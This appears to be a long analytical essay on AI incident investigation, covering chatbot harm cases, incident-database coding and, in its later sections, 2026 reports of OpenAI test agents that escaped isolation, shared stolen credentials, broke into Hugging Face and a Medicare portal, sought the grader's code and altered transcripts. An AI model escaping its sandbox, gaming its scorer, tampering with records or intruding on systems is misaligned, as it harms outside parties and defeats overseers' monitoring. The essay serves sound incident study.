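Several families have since sued OpenAI over suicides that they blame partly on GPT-4o. Their claims are more serious than anything in the records above but less settled. Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), a firm representing plaintiffs, announced seven suits in California on 6 November 2025. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

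One lawsuit concerns Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old from Texas who died in July 2025. According to PolitiFact, his family said he first used ChatGPT for everyday topics such as recipes and coursework, and that the conversations became intensely emotional after OpenAI released GPT-4o. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents plaintiffs, says the complaint accuses OpenAI of bypassing its safety tests. In February 2026, similar suits were being coordinated in San Francisco Superior Court. These are allegations, and none of these sources reports a court finding on what caused his death.

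The dates also limit what anyone can blame on the April update. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose case prompted a statement by a federal regulator, died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update was released. Shamblin died more than two months after OpenAI withdrew it. The lawsuits concern GPT-4o more generally, so OpenAI's admission about one update cannot prove their claims.

OpenAI's account does support the narrower claim that a general-purpose chatbot was doing some of a helpline's work without a helpline's staff. The company wrote that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus of its safety work. A court would need to establish what ChatGPT was designed to do when a user was in danger, what it did, and whether anyone at OpenAI could have known, to determine whether a transfer to a person failed in Shamblin's case.

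### Where information failed to reach someone

| Case | Vendor and deployer | User | Human backup | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tessa | Cass supplied it to NEDA | Visitors to NEDA's website | A helpline that NEDA was closing, and a separate crisis text service | News of the upgrade, which NEDA says it never received; possibly earlier complaints |
| Air Canada | Vendor unknown; Air Canada deployed it | Jake Moffatt | Telephone and refund staff | A check of the chatbot against current policy; the chat itself, when Moffatt telephoned |
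| GPT-4o update | OpenAI was both | ChatGPT users | None described in OpenAI's account | A measure of sycophancy; enough weight for the testers' doubts |
| Shamblin (alleged) | OpenAI was both | Zane Shamblin | Not established | Not established |

The GPT-4o update shows that information can get lost even when one company controls everything, and dividing the work between companies adds another place to lose it. A deployer can reduce that risk with a contract that requires the vendor to announce every change, keep the old version available and wait for approval before switching. Such a contract would have given NEDA a reason to repeat at least some of the researchers' tests. If Rauws is right that the snack advice was already in the script, the contract would not have helped with that, and someone would still have needed to read the transcripts.

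Telling users that a person is available as backup does little if that person cannot see the conversation, as may have happened at Air Canada, or if the organization is about to close the service. Deciding when to bring in a person is also difficult. Tessa's crisis module activated nine times during the researchers' review, once because a user wrote that negative conversations were "only hurting myself". Tessa asked about suicide, the conversation went into a loop, and the user left. A chatbot that transfers too many people by mistake could overload its human staff, as false sepsis alerts overload nurses, but a stricter trigger would miss more people in danger.

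### What tribunals, companies and journalists leave out

A small claims tribunal decides who owes what, using the evidence the parties provide. Air Canada did not describe its chatbot or submit the contract terms it relied on. The tribunal could decide the case without this information, but an accident investigator would have had to ask for it.

Company statements can include internal details that nobody else has. OpenAI's account is more credible where the company admits a mistake than where it describes good intentions, but it leaves out who made the decision and what test results they saw. NEDA's early statements show that a deployer's description of its own software can be unreliable. In spring 2023, a NEDA spokesperson was still describing Tessa as rule-based, in a *Motherboard* report archived by the AI Incident Database, though Cass had changed the chatbot the year before.

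Journalists can report conflicting claims, as Michigan Public did with Cass and NEDA, but they cannot compel organizations to produce their records. They also tend to hear about failures that produce striking screenshots. A review in Psychiatric Times (2025) calls its evidence on harmful chatbots "necessarily anecdotal" because nobody had monitored the harms systematically. These cases therefore cannot show how often updates or failed handoffs cause harm.

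Regulators and courts may be able to obtain more information. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission approved a study of companion chatbots under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it order companies to answer questions about their business. Meador (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*, cited the Raine case in connection with the study and described the claims about ChatGPT's role as allegations. Plaintiffs can also demand internal documents during a lawsuit, though a settlement may keep them from the public.

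## Reviews across many incidents

A handful of well-documented failures cannot show how common their causes are. To find out, some researchers have compared well-known AI failures with each other or with older disasters. Others have interviewed officials who work with AI, or sorted hundreds of publicly reported incidents by cause.

### Alignment problems matched to real failures

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) set out five problems that could lead machine learning systems to cause accidents. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) lists them as negative side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration and robustness to distributional change. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Raji and Dobbe chose three of the five and looked for real failures that fitted them.

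Safe exploration means limiting the harm a system can do while it is still learning. Raji and Dobbe linked it to the Uber crash in Tempe and the Tesla crash near Williston, because both companies used public roads to collect data for improving their software. As in Dobbe's other work, they focus on the safeguards around the software. Researchers had already studied one of these, "safe interruptibility", a person's ability to stop the system. The original framing covers whether a safeguard exists and works, but not whether people use it. The Tesla driver could have overridden Autopilot but was not ready to, and Uber's managers could have reviewed recordings of their operators but rarely did.

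Raji and Dobbe's example of negative side effects is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve Netflix's recommendations. A lawsuit accused the company of exposing subscribers' private viewing records. The alleged harm came from how Netflix tried to build a better model, not from anything the model did. Raji and Dobbe add that a company may knowingly accept harm to other people. The 2016 paper covered only "harmful and unexpected results", so this objection is about its scope and does not show that the paper was wrong.

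Scalable oversight concerns goals that are too vague or take too many resources to check often. Raji and Dobbe's example is IBM Watson at the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, which spent $62 million on the system over five years. Privacy laws kept patient records from the developers, so they relied on medical guidelines and journal articles, and the resulting advice was often too general to help doctors. Raji and Dobbe also say the program shut down because a cancer drug that arrived in 2018 changed treatment guidelines faster than Watson could adapt, but the drug can't explain the hospital's break with Watson, which an article they cite had already reported in 2017.

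They make a more important mistake about Uber, writing that the NTSB declared the company's inadequate safety culture the official cause. The Board traced several contributing factors to that culture but named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. This mistake weakens their conclusion that the reported causes of such cases are "hardly ever attributed to a technological malfunction".

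Four cases can show that the 2016 vocabulary misses some causes, but they are too few to support "hardly ever". Including the two omitted problems might also have made the original paper look better. Reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend, resembles what happened when OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings helped make GPT-4o flatter its users. Distributional change, a difference between the conditions in training and in use, may have contributed to the surge in sepsis alerts during the first wave of COVID-19.

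### Six lessons from older disasters

*Unsafe at any AUC*, by Joshua Kroll, Andrew Smart, Stuart Geiger and Abigail Jacobs, compares AI with a much wider range of disasters. It sorts the organizational causes of those disasters into six "unlearned lessons" and looks for the same patterns in AI. The table gives one disaster for each lesson.

| Lesson | Earlier disaster | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
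| Poor risk perception | Operators and regulators trusted the Therac-25 radiation machine and discounted early incidents | Developers of a healthcare score overlooked the bias in using cost to represent need |
| Incentives | Boeing told regulators that a 737 MAX subsystem had performed well in a military tanker, though it differed in the new aircraft | Companies reward releases and growth, and safety reviewers cannot veto a launch |
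| Permanent rush | The US Navy cut safety work from an overhaul to return the submarine *Scorpion* to service sooner | Companies ship test versions that customers come to depend on |
| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank changed its risk model's assumptions after a stress test exposed a weakness | Meta ignored its own research on Instagram and teenage girls, according to a former employee |
| Safe components do not make a safe system | Chernobyl's engineers made seemingly minor changes to the control rods and kept poor records | Developers treat benchmarks and filters as proof of safety |
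| Kick the can | The pilots of Air France Flight 447 took the blame for a crash that also involved their automation | Uber's operator took the blame in Tempe |

The paper names a particular AI system for only three of its six lessons: poor risk perception, "no bad news" and "kick the can". For the other three, it describes AI industry habits without tying them to an incident. The GPT-4o update could serve as an example for the lesson on incentives, if the employees who said that managers put engagement first were right.

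The *Challenger* explosion shows why it may not be enough to let staff speak up. A few engineers repeatedly warned that launching in cold weather was dangerous, but NASA and its contractor, under pressure to launch, went ahead anyway. Kroll and his co-authors conclude that people who raise concerns need the power to affect decisions. They find a partial model in site reliability engineering, which large technology companies use to keep their services running. Leaders agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate, and engineers can delay new features when a service exceeds that limit. This is encouraging evidence that organizational controls can work in software, although site reliability engineering accepts some failures, while system safety aims to prevent losses altogether.

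The paper recommends STAMP but warns against relying on it too heavily. The analyst decides where the system ends and which losses count, and the results hold only within those limits. The more detailed the analysis, the more likely people are to mistake passing it for being safe. For example, a thorough analysis of the Tessa chatbot in early 2022 could have covered its scripts, its users and NEDA's staff and still left out the vendor's power to change the software. The analysis would have looked complete, and NEDA might have had even less reason to check for changes.

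### Interviews with Dutch officials

Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues (2024), in *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector*, interviewed 12 professionals who work with machine learning at ten Dutch government organizations about what could go wrong. Half worked for bodies that used machine learning and half for agencies that supervised its use. They included data scientists, managers and a researcher.

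The interviewers asked broadly about risks and ways to reduce them. The researchers then labeled passages in the transcripts, starting with categories from Leveson's work and adding others as they read. After a second researcher had joined the coding, they had 51 labels attached to 328 passages. They grouped these into five kinds of risk:

- *Organizational complexity.* A citizen kept receiving wrong decisions because one agency misinterpreted data that another had supplied.
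- *Weak safety culture.* Checklists encouraged staff to stop thinking about safety, and organizations hid mistakes for fear of a political reaction.
- *Lack of knowledge.* Civil servants had to check a model's output without the training to do so, and temporary consultants took their expertise with them when they left.
- *Poor data and algorithms.* Models left out important variables or learned the biases of earlier decisions.
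- *System complexity.* One algorithm's bad output could become another's input.

Several of these causes also appear in studies of single cases. The untrained civil servants resemble the Duke nurses who could not explain Sepsis Watch to doctors, and the misread data is an example of a failed handoff between agencies. Most interviewees also named data or algorithm quality as a risk, though one official doubted that things often went wrong in the technical details.

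Delfos and colleagues also list four ideas from system safety that the interviewees had missed or underemphasized: explicit safety goals, attention to wider social causes when designing a system, a defined control structure, and the drift toward danger that Rasmussen described. All four may matter, but the interviews provide little support for them. The researchers counted it in favor of Leveson's theory when an interviewee mentioned something the theory includes, and concluded that officials should pay more attention to any part that nobody mentioned. Only an answer that did not fit the theory would have counted against it, and most answers can fit a theory this broad.

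Delfos and colleagues recorded what officials perceive as risks, so their study cannot show how often those risks lead to harm. They also did not change any system or measure an improvement, although *Unsafe at any AUC* cites the study as part of the evidence that the system-safety approach has made AI systems more fit for purpose.

### How researchers code an incident database

AI incident databases collect public reports of harm involving AI. People submit and review entries for the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, two of the best known, while the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor gathers them automatically. To count causes, researchers define categories in a codebook, then assign them to each incident based on the articles about it.

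An early attempt, *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022), focused on technical causes. Annotators label each system's goal, the methods it used and the technical causes of its failure. If a system produced a bad translation, for example, the annotator can tell its goal from the news report. The annotator then looks up earlier translation failures and asks experts which methods such a system probably used, and infers likely causes in the same way. Annotators mark each label "known" or "potential".

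Pittaras and McGregor had so far covered 41 incidents, about 12% of the database, and 51% of their labels were only "potential". The labels for methods and causes were even less certain, because the goals were nearly always known. Assuming every goal was known, only about 39% of the method and cause labels were known. They also used past incidents to interpret new ones, so one mistaken guess could influence later labels. Their categories included no organizational causes, so none could appear in the results, though they planned to add other perspectives.

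More recent studies cover many more incidents. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, examined failures of AI that produces text, images, audio or video. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected incidents involving children. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) used a language model to code every incident, including which companies had provided or deployed the AI. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) covers AI agents. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) instead draws on production incidents in the services that run trained models, and engineers assigned the causes.

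To check whether such labels depend on who assigns them, researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people classify 100 incidents as technical or organizational, and each calls 85 of them technical. They would agree on about 74.5% by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is only 0.61. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure, and researchers conventionally want it to exceed 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions.

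| Study | Incidents | What the coders labeled | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 499 | Harms, people harmed, and technical or user causes | Two coders resolved disagreements by discussion |
| Jiao and colleagues | 1,331 | Harms and one main failure | Alpha 0.73 for harms and 0.67 for failures, on 150 incidents |
| *Whose Risks Count?* | 1,901 | Type of risk, what it affected, and companies involved | Kappa 0.92 between the model and a person, on 100 incidents |
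| *The Agent Incident Registry* | 487 | How the event came to light, how it happened, and its consequences | Not reported |
| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | 156 | One of four root causes | Kappa 0.89, on 31 incidents |

In the study of children, coders agreed less about causes than about harms. The engineers agreed much more, probably because they had narrower categories and better records. With only 31 incidents, though, their kappa could plausibly be as low as 0.75. For *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), two researchers reached 0.79 and used that score as the standard for a language model on the same task.

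As with accident methods, high agreement between coders does not make a result correct. If a journalist leaves out a cause, two coders who read the same article will both miss it.

### What the counts found

Li and colleagues assigned as many causes to each incident as seemed to apply. They found use-related causes in 301 of the 499 incidents, compared with 118 for development and evaluation, 112 for design and nine for release. The most common single cause was malicious use, with 198 incidents. Many involved deepfakes made to impersonate executives, spread political falsehoods or create sexual images without consent.

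These results don't fit either side of the argument about models and organizations well. A criminal who clones an executive's voice is not exploiting a weak safety culture like Uber's, and the model may be working as its developers intended. The provider may still share responsibility for offering the tool without restrictions, but a count of malicious users leaves that out.

Li and colleagues compare their results with an earlier study of 639 incidents, which found that most harm was not malicious and usually affected the person using the AI. In their own dataset, most of the harm fell on other people. They attribute the contrast to differences between generative AI and older systems. That is probably part of the explanation, but the classification method may also account for some of the difference, because the earlier study used language models to classify incidents and Li and colleagues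 did it by hand.

Jiao and colleagues report results more favorable to system-wide analysis. In their data, harm to children occurred most often alongside problems of deployment, governance and misuse, rather than defects in the model. They call their findings about causes provisional because agreement between coders was low. The coders had particular trouble distinguishing a system that violated the norms of its setting from an organization that broke governance rules. Li and colleagues classify a similar failure to follow norms as a fault of development. Coders who disagree on this distinction could therefore attribute the same incident to either the model or the organization, which is the comparison that matters most here.

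### Why organizational causes may be undercounted

In 2025, an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues recorded the main failure as the system's lack of reliability. They also noted that nobody had to confirm the detection before an armed response, and they attributed the incident's severity to this procedure. But they recorded only one main failure per incident, the one closest to the harm, so the missing check does not appear in their totals. Li and colleagues allowed several causes but looked for technical or user issues close to the harm, so their method is also likely to miss management decisions.

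The articles are another source of bias because they can miss organizational causes. A reporter can easily learn that a detector mistook chips for a gun, but finding out why the school had no confirmation step requires access to people and documents. Suppose that 60 of 100 incidents had an organizational cause and reporters uncovered it in 15. A coder relying on the articles would count 15 and could not tell that there were 45 more. Macrae learned much about the pressures inside Uber from journalists, but few incidents receive as much attention as a fatal crash.

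Press-based counts probably understate organizational causes in absolute terms, but they may understate causes inside the model just as much, so readers cannot assume that most of the missing causes are organizational. Li and colleagues warn that the press may also underreport faults in data collection and safety features, because companies have little reason to disclose them. The press may overreport deepfakes because they make striking stories.

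*Whose Risks Count?* identifies the companies involved in each incident, which could help other researchers request those companies' records. But knowing that a company deployed a chatbot does not show whether anyone there read the chatbot's transcripts.

### Cases chosen to fit an argument

Reviews by system-safety researchers tend to have the opposite bias. *Unsafe at any AUC* illustrates each cause of disaster with cases that earlier research had attributed to that cause. This is a sensible way to explain a lesson, but it guarantees that every case supports the lesson. The paper also says that the preconditions of disaster are common in the technology industry. If so, many companies with a culture of constant rush have never had a disaster, and we would need to compare them with the companies that have had one to learn how much rushing raises the risk.

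Access can also bias which systems analysts study. Rismani and colleagues tested STPA on a sepsis warning for premature infants, an automated insulin system and image generators, partly because they could work closely with people who knew how the systems were developed. Analysts need that access to study an organization properly, but teams that grant it may differ from those that don't.

The reviews are not fully independent either. Dobbe co-wrote the papers with Raji, Delfos and Rismani, and *Unsafe at any AUC* cites all three lines of work. Their agreement shows a consistent view within a group of researchers, but it should not count as four separate confirmations.

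### What can be said about frequency

The reviews and single cases show that some organizational causes recur. Uber and Tesla both relied on a person to catch the automation's mistakes without ensuring that the person was paying attention. NEDA and the Dutch agencies each depended on information that another organization had failed to pass on or explain. These cases involve different companies, countries and technologies, so the causes are not limited to one organization.

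No one knows how often deployed AI systems fail. Estimating the rate would require knowing how many systems are in use, how heavily people use them and how many have gone wrong, and incident databases cover only some failures. A rise in reports from one year to the next could reflect more failures, more use or more interest from journalists. A system with no reported incidents may still be unsafe, since people may not have noticed the harm or connected it with the AI.

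Even the share of reported incidents with an organizational cause is uncertain. Researchers could estimate it by drawing a random sample from a database and investigating each incident through interviews and internal records, instead of relying on the original articles. Companies would have to cooperate, or a regulator would have to compel them. Comparing these incidents with similar systems that had caused no known harm would show whether the suspected causes were more common in the incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* records whether each event came to light through an attack, an accident, a vendor's disclosure or a research demonstration, a smaller but useful step that lets readers see how much a total depends on what researchers looked for.

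## Incident reports on AI agents in 2026

Most entries in incident databases rest on news articles. For a few incidents in 2026, the public got much more detail, including timelines, message counts and extracts from the AI's own logs. In the best documented incident, in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

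OpenAI published a technical report on the attack in August. METR, which evaluates AI models, published a separate assessment by two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. That assessment, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), focused on what the agents did and wrote. OpenAI's report also covered the company's response and the training of its models.

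### How a test reached a real company

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. To pass a task, an agent must attack a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents without the safeguards in its products to measure their full ability. It relied on isolation to keep them off the internet and away from one another.

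The agents were not fully isolated, because they all got software packages from the same internal server. Some used this server to leave messages for other agents and to reach the internet, where they found login credentials that people had left exposed. They used these credentials, along with previously unknown flaws, to enter Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on part of the company's production system and downloaded four private code repositories.

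Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the message board. The assessment and its percentages cover only the minority that did.

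### Warnings and gaps at OpenAI

OpenAI's chronology shows several points at which staff could have stopped the agents before the attack.

| Date (2026) | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents left messages on the shared server and reached the internet | An internal team saw some of this activity |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
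| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocked out the server | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control, shut the server down and fixed the flaws they knew of |
| 7–8 July | Tests resumed, and agents soon reached the internet by another route | No response recorded |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | No response recorded |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
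| 19–20 July | Agents' activity inside OpenAI's systems triggered an alert | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected its agents to the attack |

OpenAI had assumed that agents without a direct internet connection were isolated. But they could all reach the package server, which was not designed to keep its users apart, and OpenAI had given many of them the same login. After the July outage, OpenAI removed the shared login and blocked the routes the agents had used. But agents still shared a server, and within about a day they found another way out.

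The decision on 27 June to let the run continue is the most puzzling part of the record, because staff had already linked the activity to an improvised message board and knew which test it came from. More than a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand what the message board meant. Unusual network activity may have looked normal in a test of hacking ability, so the decision is easier to criticize in hindsight. OpenAI does not explain what the on-call staff knew, what pressure they were under or whether they had the authority to stop the test. It says it is reviewing its response processes separately.

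Detection was also slow. The alert that led OpenAI to its own agents came eight days after the first break-in and concerned different activity, directed at OpenAI's infrastructure. Hugging Face had already discovered and announced the intrusion, and the two companies connected their investigations by comparing stolen credentials.

OpenAI's monitors, which read a model's chain of thought (the text it writes while working through a task), had focused on internal coding work rather than research runs. According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the assessment itself, already knowing what the monitors had to find, as Uber did when it simulated the Tempe crash with newer software. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and on 27 June they had let the run continue.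 OpenAI's new rule addresses this problem more directly, because it expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

### What OpenAI and METR found in the agents' behavior

Both reports trace the behavior partly to tasks the agents could not complete. OpenAI's tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them work longer.

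OpenAI found that training had rewarded similar behavior. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI's review found that both such cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during the training runs that produced the research model.

OpenAI also trains its models to divide up work through an official collaboration tool, and it believes this led some agents to improvise other channels. On the message board, agents assigned tasks, shared stolen credentials and asked others to avoid conflicting actions. Some risked their own chance of passing to run experiments whose results might help the rest.

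The most unexpected finding is the agents' interest in the scorer, the program that would grade them. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents on the board had worked out within hours how to generate the flags without attacking the target programs in the intended way. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI had not included that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags. Instead, they kept looking for ways to fool the scorer, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

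The two reports differ on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI describes an attempt to steal solutions, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that information about the scorer mattered more. They had an AI model label the apparent reasons of 100 agents that joined at the height of the attack. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' work. When it chose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' work for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they consider the two reasons hard to separate. The difference matters because removing solutions from public websites would do little about agents looking for the scorer's code.

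The agents also had no obvious way to report what they saw. A search of the transcripts found three to six in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which an agent tried to. One agent noted the breach and wrote, "We can notify? No user." OpenAI could give its agents a reporting channel, but nobody has tested whether agents in this situation would use it.

### Restating the reports without intentions

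These two reports use mental terms throughout, whereas earlier sections described a sepsis score and a vision system without ascribing goals to them. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one investigator describes their subject as the agents' "behavior and motivations". The table tries to restate five phrases from the reports as descriptions of what the agents wrote and did.

| Wording | Restatement | What it loses |
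|---|---|---|
| The attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" | Most agents wrote about finding the scorer's code before they joined the attack | A prediction that agents who already had the code would have been less likely to attack |
| Agents "believed" that the scorer would read their transcripts | Agents wrote that it would, kept searching after they could generate the flags, and experimented with altering transcripts | A single explanation for all three |
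| Agents "realized this activity was out of scope and unethical" | Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and most of them continued | The suggestion that they were to blame |
| Agents had "a general inclination to help" their peers | Agents shared results and ran risky experiments that could benefit only others | Very little |
| Models altered records "in an attempt to trick the evaluator" | Models altered records that would have shown the grader how they got the flag | Very little, if the restatement specifies which records |

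All five can be restated, but the first two lose something useful. "Motivated" implies something about what would have happened in different circumstances. Researchers could test this by giving some agents the scorer's code and checking whether fewer of them attacked. The METR team could not run this test on the research model because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident. The evidence for the motive is therefore mostly text that the agents wrote and another AI sorted.

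An agent's chain of thought may not reveal what caused its actions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites research indicating that penalizing a model for writing about cheating could lead it to hide bad behavior. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI tries to avoid training on the chain of thought. This makes the chain of thought more informative but does not guarantee that it is complete.

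"Believed" is harder to replace because it explains why agents that could already generate the flags kept working and warned newcomers not to look at the flags. Without it, an analyst has to list these actions separately or say that the model contained some representation of a scorer that reads transcripts. The second option resembles Leveson's process model, but nobody has located that representation inside the network. Describing the agents' behavior without referring to intentions is possible here, but it is clumsier and makes their next steps harder to predict.

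The failures at OpenAI can be described without reference to what the agents wanted: they shared a server, and staff let the June run continue. Explaining why staff let it continue requires knowing their goals and beliefs, as Leveson argued about people in accidents generally. The published record has the wrong emphasis, with long discussions of the agents' reasons and almost nothing about those of the on-call staff.

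### The Medicare portal and the delay in telling Australia

Unauthorized access by an AI agent had already happened elsewhere before the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI called an outlier that depended on an unusual combination of events. The attack may have been an outlier in having hundreds of agents work together. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent copied non-public statistics and internal files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

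Documents released to the Australian parliament in November show how long the news took to travel.

| Event | Date, Australian time | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI has documented the incident internally | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 29 |
| Services Australia notices the email | 11 September | 1 |
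| The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident | About 19 September | 8 |

Eighty-three of the 92 days passed before OpenAI contacted the government. For most of that time, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. It found the intrusion only in a later review of past training and evaluation runs, probably prompted by the Hugging Face attack. The next 29 days are harder to excuse because OpenAI had already documented the incident. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged problems with the company's protocols, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, which draws on BBC reporting.

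OpenAI sent its notification to an inbox that the public uses to report security flaws, which staff checked once a day. Because the email described a "security vulnerability", the agency spent several days confirming that the flaw existed. A phone call to the government's cyber security center to report a break-in would probably have reached senior officials sooner.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems itself, but Services Australia apparently learned of its breach from OpenAI. When the victim notices nothing, the public depends on the developer to search its logs and report what it finds. Australia had identified at least four cases of unauthorized access to government sites by September, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026).

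OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors its tests in real time, which he said had allowed it to notify the state of New South Wales of another case within 48 hours. If so, better monitoring cut the delay from months to days without requiring a better-behaved model. Dave Orr, head of safeguards at Anthropic, told the same committee that his company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar cases on Australian sites. This does not rule out intrusions elsewhere.

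### Applying the three questions

| Cause | Could testing the model have exposed it? | Could examining the training objective have exposed it? | Did it take study of the organization? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation depended on a shared server | Only by testing the whole environment | No | Yes |
| Staff let the June run continue | No | No | Yes |
| Monitors concentrated on coding, not research | No | No | Yes |
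| The benchmark contained impossible tasks | Yes, from the tasks no model had solved | No | To learn why they stayed in use |
| Agents went beyond their task | Yes, and training logs already showed it | Yes, because forbidden methods earned rewards | To learn why nobody had acted on it |
| Agents coordinated without permission | Yes, if many agents ran together | Partly, because training encouraged collaboration | To learn why they could reach one another |
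| Agents sought information about the scorer | Yes, from what they wrote | Perhaps | No |
| OpenAI was slow to detect the attack and notify Australia | No | No | Yes |

Model-centric analysis explains the agents' behavior well. A fault in training rewarded cheating, and OpenAI found it by reading its training logs. Those logs existed before the attack, so an earlier review could have revealed the problem. Such analysis would not have explained why staff let the June run continue or why Australia waited so long for an email.

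On the first question, the model was already being tested when it did the damage. Uber's car was also on a test drive when it killed Elaine Herzberg. In both cases, the company used the test to learn about the technology and relied on other safeguards to protect outsiders. A test that can harm people needs its own safety analysis, which a more thorough evaluation of the model would not provide.

OpenAI writes that it trained the research model during the weeks when agents could already use the shared server to exchange messages and reach the internet. The model may therefore have learned from this gap in the company's isolation to look for others. Dobbe described a similar loop in predictive policing, where biased arrests become training data. Fixing the server would not remove what the model had learned, and the model could learn the same habits again if it were retrained on the unfixed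 server.

### The records an investigator needs

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into system factors, such as training data and rewards, contextual factors, such as the task and the available tools, and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request. They then ask which records would show whether a suspected cause was present:

- *Activity logs* show what the agent received, wrote and did. At OpenAI, these included the transcripts and the messages on the shared server.
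- *System documentation and access* show how the developer trained and configured the agent, and let investigators test it again. They would help to explain why the agents cheated.
- *Information about tools* shows what the agent could reach and how those services behaved. An investigator would need it to find out why one server undermined the isolation.

Public incident databases seldom contain this information, because reporting is voluntary and the records can be sensitive. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep it and give it to investigators on request.

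The METR team got an unusually large amount of the first kind of record, with about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board. But the transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the investigators had to reconstruct it. They saw only one transcript from before 6 July, although the earliest warnings date from May.

Agents had also altered some of the records. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, that agents had made a command appear to do something it had not done. The cases they found were small experiments, but more skillful changes would have been harder to detect. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it saw had affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Wijk and colleagues unless those logs differ from the transcripts that METR received. In either case, developers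 need to keep records where the agents cannot change them.

Even with these three kinds of record, an investigator could not explain the decision of 27 June without the alert, the on-call staff's messages, the rules on who could stop a test, and interviews with the people involved. OpenAI presumably holds the documents, but memories of the decision will fade.

### Who investigated, and on whose terms

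OpenAI investigated itself, with help from the security company CrowdStrike, and decided what to publish. The report is most convincing where the company admits embarrassing facts, such as the ignored warning in June. But outsiders cannot check the analysis of training, and OpenAI has an interest in presenting the attack as a rare combination of events.

The METR team took no payment but used OpenAI's models for free in the analysis. OpenAI set the dates, agreed on the questions with the team, and could remove any information that was not already public. The investigators state that the text discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions. They were not allowed to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response or the origins of the behavior in training. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not verify it.

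The investigators had six days on site and more text than they could read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. Other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught several errors and found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. They could not rule out that it had misled them. They also admit that, while writing the report, they considered whether a harsh one might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again.

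METR envisions a much broader full investigation, covering the safeguards in place, the training runs that might have reinforced the behavior and whether the developer's planned remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR expects such an investigation to take weeks or months. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* called for investigators to have access like the NTSB's and full editorial independence, imposed by law if companies refuse.

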